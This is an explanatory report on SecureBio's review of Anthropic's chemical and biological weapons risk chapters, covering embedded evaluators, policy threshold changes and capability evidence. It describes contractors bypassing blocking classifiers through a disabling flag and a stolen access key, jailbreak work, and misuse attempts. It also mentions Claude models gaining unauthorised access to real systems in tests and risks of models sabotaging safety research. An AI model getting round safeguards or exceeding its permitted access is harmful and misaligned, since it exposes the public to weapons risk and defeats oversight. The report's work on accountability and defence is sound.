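# SecureBio's review of Anthropic's biological risk practices, October 2026

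## The October 2026 announcement and the organisations involved

SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biosecurity, the prevention of catastrophic harm from pathogens, whether natural or deliberate. In autumn 2026 it was reviewing chapters of a document in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, assesses how much those models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic mentioned the review in a post published on 15 October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*. The post mainly announced that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and assesses their risks, were beginning to use Anthropic's systems with "employee-like access".

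The METR team has six members. They have company hardware, a workspace and the use of Anthropic's internal tools, with access close to that of the company's own risk assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Outsiders who work inside a company with this level of access are called embedded evaluators.

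SecureBio's part in the post was smaller. Anthropic listed SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators already at work, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic also said that SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapters of the August 2026 Risk Report, after a pilot review in July, and that Anthropic would consider an engagement with wider access once SecureBio had finished. So SecureBio gained no new access on 15 October, and the post contained no new findings about biology.

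As far as either organisation has disclosed, SecureBio's review covers some chapters of one document, rather than Anthropic's biological risk practices directly. For example, Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its biology filters. SecureBio can judge what Anthropic writes about that vetting, but Anthropic has not announced that SecureBio will inspect the vetting itself.

### The three organisations

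Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is one of the few companies developing the most advanced AI, and it has always presented itself as unusually concerned about the risks of the technology it sells.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, co-founded SecureBio. One of its groups has little to do with AI and runs a detection system that flags suspicious genetic sequences. The AI team, which is the relevant part here, tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Ben Mueller is SecureBio's executive director and Seth Donoughe is its director of AI. The team's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a large benchmark that researchers use to compare AI models with human experts. The team has since built tests of whether AI agents can carry out parts of a biological workflow, such as using specialised design software to alter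 a viral protein, rather than only answer questions about one. Mueller and Donoughe also write that all the frontier labs have cited SecureBio's evaluations in the documents that accompany their major releases.

Governments also pay for this work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations in support of the EU's AI Act, as part of a consortium under the research organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio had earlier received an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

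METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation around the end of 2023. It specialises in studying what AI systems can do on their own and what happens if they do it badly or against their developers' wishes.

SecureBio usually carries out model assessments, in which it tests a model itself by running benchmarks on it. Its work on Anthropic's August Risk Report is an external review, a written judgement of whether the company's argument about risk is sound. A model can score alarmingly well on a virology test while the safeguards around it hold, and a company's argument that its model is harmless can be weak even if the model is harmless. Mueller and Donoughe concede that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk. Anthropic has to make that inference in a Risk Report, and a reviewer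 has to decide whether it is justified.

### Risk Reports and the policy behind them

A Risk Report is a document in which Anthropic argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are and what reduces them. The first under the current policy was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, and the company expected to publish a new one every three to six months. Anthropic already published a system card with every new model, which mainly described what that model could do. A Risk Report covers security and safeguards as well as abilities, includes all of the company's models, even those that only its own staff use, and gives an overall judgement for each risk.

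The February report covered four threats. Two concerned AI systems acting with considerable independence: sabotage by a model inside an organisation that relies on it, and research so heavily automated that it upsets the balance of power or creates further dangers. The other two concerned chemical and biological weapons. The Known-weapons threat is that a model could help people with basic technical training make existing weapons. The Novel-weapons threat is that a model could replace or speed up the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

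| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known-weapons threat | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel-weapons threat | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Of the four subjects, Anthropic rated the risk highest for new chemical and biological weapons (the last row), and it was least confident in that estimate. The chapters SecureBio received cover this subject.

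For each threat, Anthropic undertook to estimate both the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic then concluded that its development and deployment of AI to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion may be right, but Anthropic was judging whether it should continue its own work, which is reason enough to want someone else to review it.

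These reports are required by the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework and first released in September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger precautions. In earlier versions, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required precautions in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, treats the Risk Reports as part of the compensation for the change and notes that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in place.

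This history makes outside review more important. Any outsider can check, at least in principle, whether the company has kept a promise to stop, but a promise to publish its reasoning helps only if someone with the relevant knowledge and access to the evidence can judge whether that reasoning is good.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force at the start of December 2026. Its section on Risk Reports includes a part on external review, which covers the selection of reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of their reviews. With version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors to the company's board. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has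 a section on these changes to governance and review.

The Trust can therefore ask for a review that management has not sought, and can refuse a reviewer it finds too friendly. This is a real check, though an internal one, since the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and brought three new versions into effect between the end of April and early July.

### From the February report to the October post

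Outside organisations reviewed different chapters of the February report. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the chapter on automated research, in an original and an updated version. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the updated review anticipated. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework of proposals for governments, which included requiring frontier developers to use external evaluators. In July, SecureBio published its pilot review of the chemical and biological chapters, in which it agreed with Anthropic's two ratings.

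On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. The incidents had nothing to do with biology, and in each case the testers had deliberately run the models without their cybersecurity safeguards. But they raised the question of who, apart from Anthropic, could establish what had happened. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, that it was planning an independent review with METR.

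The August Risk Report came out on 14 August, while this was under way, and described the position as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic made an awkward disclosure about its blocking classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and stop those in which users seek dangerous help. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers for biological weapons had not been running during a very large number of exchanges with contractors. An outsider relying on earlier public documents would have had trouble finding this gap.

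In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, as Anthropic summarises it, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The 15 October post was the first report on how Anthropic was keeping these promises.

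METR's publications since then belong to two different arrangements. On 20 October it published a review of the August report's chapter on misalignment, the problem of models acting on goals their developers did not intend. According to the review, its writers had taken on the job before the new arrangement and did not have the access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. SecureBio's position on access was about the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR describes it as a high-access assessment.

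None of these METR publications is about weapons. Based on what Anthropic has announced so far, specialists in autonomous AI have the most access to the company, and specialists in biology have much less.

### Why Anthropic wants outside evaluators

Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions about risk but holds information it cannot publish. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore shows the material to a third party and lets that party publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, so that the public need not take Anthropic's word for everything.

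The argument is stronger for biology than for most subjects. If a model gave unusually good advice on one step in producing a pathogen, the transcript would be the best evidence of the danger, but it would also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause serious harm if published. Anthropic could not safely publish it, so unless a few qualified people read the transcript and report on it, the public would have only Anthropic's account. The argument is weaker for commercial secrets, because the company could choose to publish those and accept the harm to its business.

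Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, independence and the freedom to publish, as well as access. On the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told a conference that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio is an obvious choice for its expertise. Consistency is harder to achieve because there is not yet a common standard for what an evaluator should see or how it should report, and each company settles the terms with each evaluator by contract.

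### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's model for this arrangement is banking supervision. A bank knows its own risks in more detail than any outsider can, so supervisors station resident examiners in the largest banks to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Amodei used the comparison in September, and the company repeated it in October. The comparison fits in one respect, because an AI developer also knows things about its products that outsiders cannot discover by using them, and a reviewer based at the company will learn more than someone who only reads the published report.

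The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR and SecureBio lack a regulator's authority over Anthropic. A bank in the United States cannot refuse examiners, and the regulators they work for can issue supervisory warnings and bring enforcement actions. Anthropic invited METR and SecureBio, and wrote that it was admitting evaluators voluntarily and that all frontier developers should do the same. An evaluator that concludes a safeguard is inadequate can tell Anthropic and, within the terms of its contract, the public, but it cannot order a repair or hold up a release.

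Bank examiners also differ from outside AI evaluators in whom they report to. Examiners report mostly in confidence to an authority that can act on their findings. AI evaluators have no such authority to report to, so publication is nearly all the leverage they have. Limiting what they may publish therefore weakens their influence more than it would an examiner's.

Regulators with legal powers do not always use them vigorously. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that federal regulators decided to limit their own warnings and enforcement actions and concentrate on material financial risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted the new limits scrapped, partly because of risks from AI. But that dispute is about how public officials should use powers they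 already have. Anthropic seems to accept that invitation alone is not a lasting basis for outside review. Besides its June proposals, it has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a plan on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

The comparison with banking was made for METR's team. Anthropic has announced no resident role for SecureBio, which did its pilot review using an unredacted copy of the report, additional material and the company's written answers to its questions. In banking, a reviewer working this way would be called an outside consultant.

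## What SecureBio is reviewing

The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Section 4 covers chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic gave the Known-weapons and Novel-weapons threats a chapter each, and it still makes a separate argument about each.

For each threat, Anthropic describes who might cause harm and how, presents evidence on how much its models would help, describes the safeguards, and rates the remaining risk. An error at any of these steps can make the rating wrong. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an external review will address whether Anthropic's report contains enough information to assess the risk, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and why, and what would reduce the risk further.

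### The Known-weapons threat

The threshold here, which Anthropic calls CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses it if it could significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls the threshold for novel weapons CB-2.

Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could make existing weapons without a model, so it leaves them out of this half of the argument. As thezvi objects, this assumption is close to true by definition. Making a difficult job much easier also matters, even for a group that could have done it anyway.

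The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes in their joint system card as two configurations of one model. Fable is the version for general use and has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology. Anthropic also had two models that it did not plan to release widely. It considers one of these, Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Constantin, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, so there is less evidence about the strongest model than about the weaker ones. Only staff use Model 2, so it could add to the risk mainly through theft or misuse by an insider.

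The case for a low rating rests mainly on the safeguards, because Anthropic does not claim that its models are too weak to help. According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because the model could supply specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time.

Anthropic commits in its policy to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it first deployed in May 2025. The most important are the blocking classifiers. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these and controls who gets an exemption. It looks for weaknesses by attacking its own safeguards (red-teaming), paying outsiders to report flaws (bug bounties) and gathering intelligence on people who try to misuse its models. Other measures protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained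 model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

People usually try to beat a classifier with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions. thezvi reads the report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. This means that Anthropic's other searches miss jailbreaks that a capable outsider can find, and nobody has shown that the institute is the most capable attacker possible.

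Anthropic rated the remaining risk low. It has withdrawn its more favourable February rating for reasons related to the classifiers.

### The Novel-weapons threat

Anthropic uses a more elaborate threshold for novel weapons, which it explains in Section 1.3.2 of the August report. A model crosses it if it can functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic takes this to mean that a well-resourced team with the model could do the whole job, from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

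The policy's footnotes explain its terms. Anthropic uses "a small number of specialists" to mean something like hundreds. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The weapons must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed baseline, Anthropic could compare each model with the one before it, find only a small step each time, and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

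This wording dates from 26 May 2026, when version 3.3 of the policy took effect. The changes were these:

| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| What the model must be able to do | "Significantly help" | Take the place of a world-leading specialist across the whole process |
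| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The second row makes the threshold harder to reach, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The third makes it easier, because weapons on the scale of COVID-19 now count.

Anthropic called the change a clarification. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote that its arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes the system card in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

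The May revision may have decided whether Anthropic's models met the threshold. In the August report, as Constantin summarises it, Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift (extra ability) to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift is very hard to tell apart from significant help, which was the old wording. Anthropic can answer that it always had the replacement of rare experts in mind, and that the old wording was loose enough to cover almost any useful model. thezvi considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. SecureBio could settle much of this by saying how the current models would fare under each wording.

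For models that cross the threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry protect model weights to roughly SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. It still protects its weights at the ASL-3 level, and thezvi criticises the company for treating state-backed attackers as out of scope. Yet Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological programmes, and adds that frontier AI could accelerate them. Anthropic's description of the threat therefore includes actors that its weight security is not meant to stop.

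Apart from weight security, Anthropic plans to address novel weapons by applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying pathways and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early.

#### How likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is

thezvi reports Anthropic's estimates for parts of this argument. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor attempts to build such a weapon, and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, the estimated chance that the weapon is released, deliberately or accidentally, is 5% to 20% per decade.

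Multiplying the three probabilities gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic discusses overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times as high, or about what ten such actors would produce. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how many actors Anthropic counts, and thezvi asks what that number is. He also thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is too low for large states that expect to succeed, and the estimated chance of release is far too low given the history of accidents.

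The top of the range is 0.2% a year. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it anticipates that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. On those figures, a 0.2% chance of the novel weapon carries about twice the expected damage of a 1% chance of another COVID-19. That risk may still count as "low" if the question is how much of it Anthropic's models add. But a reviewer should make the company show how it gets from these numbers to "low", especially as thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

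#### What the models can and cannot do

Anthropic assesses capability using models' performance on typical biological tasks, uplift trials, comparisons with experts, and the impressions of experts who have worked with the models. Much of this evidence first appeared in the Mythos 5 system card. Anthropic thinks the models know a great deal but are weaker at producing expert-level ideas and at strategic judgement, the ability to tell which of several plausible approaches is worth pursuing. It therefore thinks a team is unlikely to gain much from a single conversation, and that long collaboration with a model is more dangerous.

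thezvi disputes the inference. A team might have good strategists and be stuck at one or two particular points, for want of a technique or a fact, and then a single good answer could be worth a great deal. Which picture is right depends on what actually holds such teams back. That is a question about biology more than about AI, and one on which SecureBio should have more to offer than most reviewers.

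In August, Anthropic rated the novel-weapons threat low with substantial uncertainty, the same as in February. A Benzinga story reposted by Webull reported that Anthropic rated both weapons threats low, with the uncertainty applying to the novel one.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's case on known weapons depends on the classifiers, but for most of a year they did not run for about 50,000 people with access to the company's human feedback platforms. On these platforms, contractors converse with models and judge their answers, and Anthropic uses the results to train later models. These people produced around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only choose between fixed answers.

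The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended for internal use only. Traffic from the platforms carried this flag, which switched off blocking. It also switched off logging, so the system did not record suspicious traffic or send it for review. Constantin explains that nobody could find such traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. A company can normally notice a broken filter because the number of blocked conversations drops, but that number didn't drop here because it had never included conversations from these platforms.

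Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet contractors. It says many of those vendors could not have screened out even CB-1 threat actors, the people with modest technical training covered by the Known-weapons threat. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

#### The search

Anthropic then went back through the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a human had sent during the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin gives a breakdown by origin, from which the middle figure follows by subtraction:

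| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | How many staff read, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

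Few companies would search 133 million past exchanges and publish the result. The search makes large-scale, open misuse look unlikely, but how much more it rules out depends on details that SecureBio can ask about.

The most important question is how often Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous conversation. People read fewer than a hundred transcripts, so the result depends on whether the model flagged the right ones. If it had overlooked half of the dangerous conversations, the table would look just as reassuring. Anthropic could measure this by mixing in transcripts that experts have already judged dangerous and counting how many the model catches. These would need to include subtle ones because, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The search covered what people asked, so it could also miss a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

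The 378 red-teaming transcripts can't be assumed innocent just because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic had conceded that a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job, and the job would have given that person cover. The random sample of 30 transcripts helps a little. If none of the 30 was a real problem, there could still be up to about 34 problem transcripts among the 378, at the 95% confidence level, and even one would matter.

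A reviewer could also ask whether anyone matched the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams to work those teams had been assigned. This is less of a concern than the similar question about its vendors' contractors, because Anthropic knows its employees much better.

It would also be useful to know whether Anthropic grouped the transcripts by person, rather than only searching individual conversations. Short conversations are reassuring only if they are unrelated, and a patient user could have spread a project over dozens of them without any one looking alarming. In addition, the instructions concerned biological content, while the chapters under review also cover chemical weapons.

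#### What the gap did to the ratings

In the August report, Anthropic admits that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revises its February rating of the Known-weapons threat to low. SecureBio had agreed with the original rating in its July review, before Anthropic published the correction. This does not count heavily against SecureBio, because the document it reviewed left out the platforms, but it shows how much such a review depends on the document covering every risk.

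Constantin reports that the discovery has made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it hasn't found. Searching old transcripts can't rule them out, because they would be in systems that nobody has thought to search. thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry about this. If he heard that someone had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak. Red-teaming and bug bounties test how well a classifier resists attack when it is running, and are a poor way to discover that it is off.

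A smaller incident on the same platforms supports his view. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outsider, rather than from its own alerts, that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to query models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, and thezvi agrees that the contractors were probably not seeking biological weapons.

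SecureBio can ask Anthropic to list every way people access its models, with evidence that the classifiers run on each. If Anthropic can do this, the rating becomes much easier to believe.

### Testing the capability evidence

The classifiers matter less if the models are not much help to begin with. For the Known-weapons threat, the best direct evidence of how much the models help comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory, about half with AI models and the rest with the internet alone. The tasks modelled parts of a virologist's laboratory work, and the main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

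Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it did so, or about four people and five people, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not significantly. When the researchers later pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

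This trial deserves weight because it measured what people did at the bench, while most other evidence is models' written answers to questions. It suggests that in mid-2025 an AI model did not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But it is weak evidence that AI gives no help, since the range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. So few people finished in either group that the main measure could have detected only a very large effect. The participants were also novices, so the trial has little bearing on the trained teams of the Novel-weapons threat. The models tested are also old for this field, about a year older than Anthropic's strongest models in the August report.

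Anthropic knows about this kind of evidence but still treats its strongest models as if they had crossed the CB-1 threshold. In the August report, it cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times, which matches the trial's estimate. thezvi says that uplift of that size would not worry him much, because AI speeds up nearly all mental work. He would worry about a factor of ten, or about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do before. Anthropic's caution is reasonable, because a small trial of old models is a poor reason to remove safeguards, and keeping an unneeded safeguard does far less harm than lacking a needed one.

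Nobody has run a comparable trial for the Novel-weapons threat, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since only a few hundred people have the relevant skill. Anthropic has to rely on expert opinion and proxy tests. In September 2026, outside researchers examined how it had done so for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Mythos 5.1 and its general-use version, Fable 5.1. The researchers had only the public evidence. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but objected to how Anthropic had reached that view.

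The critics found that Anthropic's judgement relied heavily on a small number of people. Its main reason was that the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when experts and others tested it. Possibly fewer than ten experts took part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. As far as the critics could tell, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May. They accepted that human testing is valuable, but warned that it may become too slow as models improve and the time for testing shrinks.

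Anthropic's choice of human experts is defensible, because experts can assess whether a model has good scientific judgement and automated tests mostly can't. Thezvi, a demanding critic, agrees that formal tests of technical knowledge reveal little. But this doesn't justify using only three experts, since one who is unusually impressed or unimpressed can change the conclusion.

The critics also suspected under-elicitation, where a test fails to draw out what a model can really do. One automated task involved designing biological sequences. Human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (units of text), which would cost $50 at Anthropic's prices. The critics estimated that a suitable scientist would be paid $150 to $250 an hour, making the human effort worth $300 to $750. Allowing for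 other differences, they estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

Anthropic set similar time limits for the model and the people it was compared with. This is reasonable for a comparison, but less so for finding out what a determined team could get from the model, since such a team would pay for more computing. The critics asked Anthropic to raise the budget, to show how the score changes as the budget grows, or to justify the limit. Showing how the score changes would cost little and be informative, because the concern would largely go away if the score levels off.

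The critics' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. For other risks, including the risk of models acting autonomously, Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version to examine before release. It reported nothing similar for chemical and biological weapons, where it relied most on private opinion and had become less sure of its own conclusion. The critics wanted every major release to get the kind of review that SecureBio had given the February report.

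### What has changed since 15 July

SecureBio's current review cannot meet that request, because the August report describes Anthropic as it was on 15 July. That was thirty days before publication, the longest gap the policy allows, and Anthropic had introduced the thirty-day rule only a week earlier. It did so because a thorough report is easier to write without last-minute changes. But the rule also means that a reviewer who takes two or three months judges a situation that is four months old.

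The safeguards on Fable 5 are the clearest example. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people could use it for other things while the company worked on the biological risks. In August it loosened those safeguards. A near-total block annoys biologists, but it is fairly easy to defend in a risk report, since the classifier only has to recognise that a question is about biology. Once Anthropic allows ordinary biology questions, the classifier has to separate dangerous research from legitimate research that looks much the same, which is harder and gives clever misusers more chances. The change may well have been sensible, given what researchers lose when a model refuses to discuss their subject. But a favourable review of July's safeguards would not be evidence for the looser ones.

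Anthropic has also kept replacing its classifiers. On 19 October it recorded that it had finished building an automated red-teaming system, ahead of a target of January 2027. It had compared the system with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and covering three generations of classifiers. So the classifiers may have changed during the review, even though they are the safeguard SecureBio can read about in most detail. The automated system will help if it finds holes faster, but like the bounties, it tests only classifiers that are switched on.

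In September, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) disclosed five cases of biological misuse among the operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful. The actors had used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

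Anthropic deserves some credit for catching these cases, which is the purpose of its threat intelligence. But they also count against it, because they show that the attempts in its probability estimate are more than hypothetical. An attempt to misuse a chatbot is still very different from a well-resourced weapons programme. Much of the period the cases cover was before 15 July, so Anthropic may have known of some of them when it wrote the August report. SecureBio could ask whether it did, and whether they affected the 1% to 10% estimate for attempts.

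New models have also arrived. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1, and in November Anthropic judged that the newer model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in a November post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic publishes these judgements in system cards, whereas its policy provides for external review of Risk Reports. So even if the August report is thoroughly reviewed, the models people are using can go without any outside review of their weapons risk, at least until the next Risk Report, which Anthropic's schedule puts no later than mid-February 2027.

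## SecureBio's first review, July 2026

SecureBio published a pilot review in July 2026, the only review of this kind it is known to have finished so far. The pilot covered the chapters on known and novel weapons in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and its conclusions were about one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

By July, Anthropic had stronger models, including Mythos 5, so readers learned little from the pilot about the models that worried people most. The pilot was more useful as a trial of the method, and it is the best available guide to what SecureBio's review of the August chapters will look like.

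### How SecureBio carried out the review

According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received an unredacted copy of the February report and 110 pages of additional material. It also asked more than 70 follow-up questions, which Anthropic answered over two months. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review.

This was a lot of material compared with what the public could read. In the February report, Anthropic covered novel weapons in about seven pages, roughly three of them on how people were using the models and what the models could do. The safeguards, the overall rating, the outlook and the discussion of other models all began on the same page. That is enough room to state an argument, but not to show much of the evidence. Anthropic divided the known-weapons chapter more finely, with a separate part on whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how the company had fixed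 them.

When METR reviewed the August chapter on misalignment, it read an unredacted version containing examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that METR then judged two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research to be riskier, and the monitoring to be weaker, than the public text suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. The public version of a biology chapter probably omits at least as much, because much of the evidence on weapons is an information hazard. 春夏冬 does not say whether the redacted passages made SecureBio more or less worried.

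The follow-up questions are harder to judge, because 春夏冬 gives their number but not their content. Seventy questions in two months is about eight a week, which suggests steady work. But asking what Anthropic means by "expert" only clarifies the text, whereas SecureBio could test the text's claims by requesting transcripts of sessions in which experts found the model unhelpful. If most of the 70 questions were clarifications, SecureBio understood Anthropic's argument well but checked little of it. Readers would learn more about the pilot from a list of the questions, with the dangerous details removed, than from their number.

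春夏冬 also does not mention SecureBio running any tests of its own on Opus 4.6. When SecureBio assesses a model, it follows published principles for gathering its own evidence. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure the underlying ability. It also keeps some test tasks private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. If a model does much better on tasks that others have seen, it may have learned the answers in training. As far as 春夏冬 describes the pilot, all the evidence came from Anthropic.

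SecureBio has tested other developers' models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That experience should help it notice if a company describes a model as much weaker in biology than comparable ones.

The researchers who criticised Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September pointed to the pilot as an example of the least that a developer should allow. They said an outside assessor needs all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, and answers to follow-up questions. The 110 pages are unlikely to have held all the data behind two chapters on weapons, since the transcripts of a few long expert sessions could fill that many. SecureBio probably worked largely from Anthropic's summaries of its evidence. That is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but it means SecureBio had to trust the people who wrote the summaries.

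### What SecureBio concluded

SecureBio agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of substantially enabling catastrophic outcomes involving known weapons. For novel weapons, it agreed that the risk was low, with substantial uncertainty. 春夏冬 reports these conclusions in Japanese, so SecureBio's English wording may differ slightly.

The words "substantially enable" narrow the claim. If a group used Opus 4.6 to save a few afternoons of reading and would have succeeded without it, the resulting catastrophe would presumably not count. This is a sensible way to measure what a model adds, but people could disagree about how much help is substantial. Anthropic's old threshold for novel weapons had the same problem with the words "significantly help".

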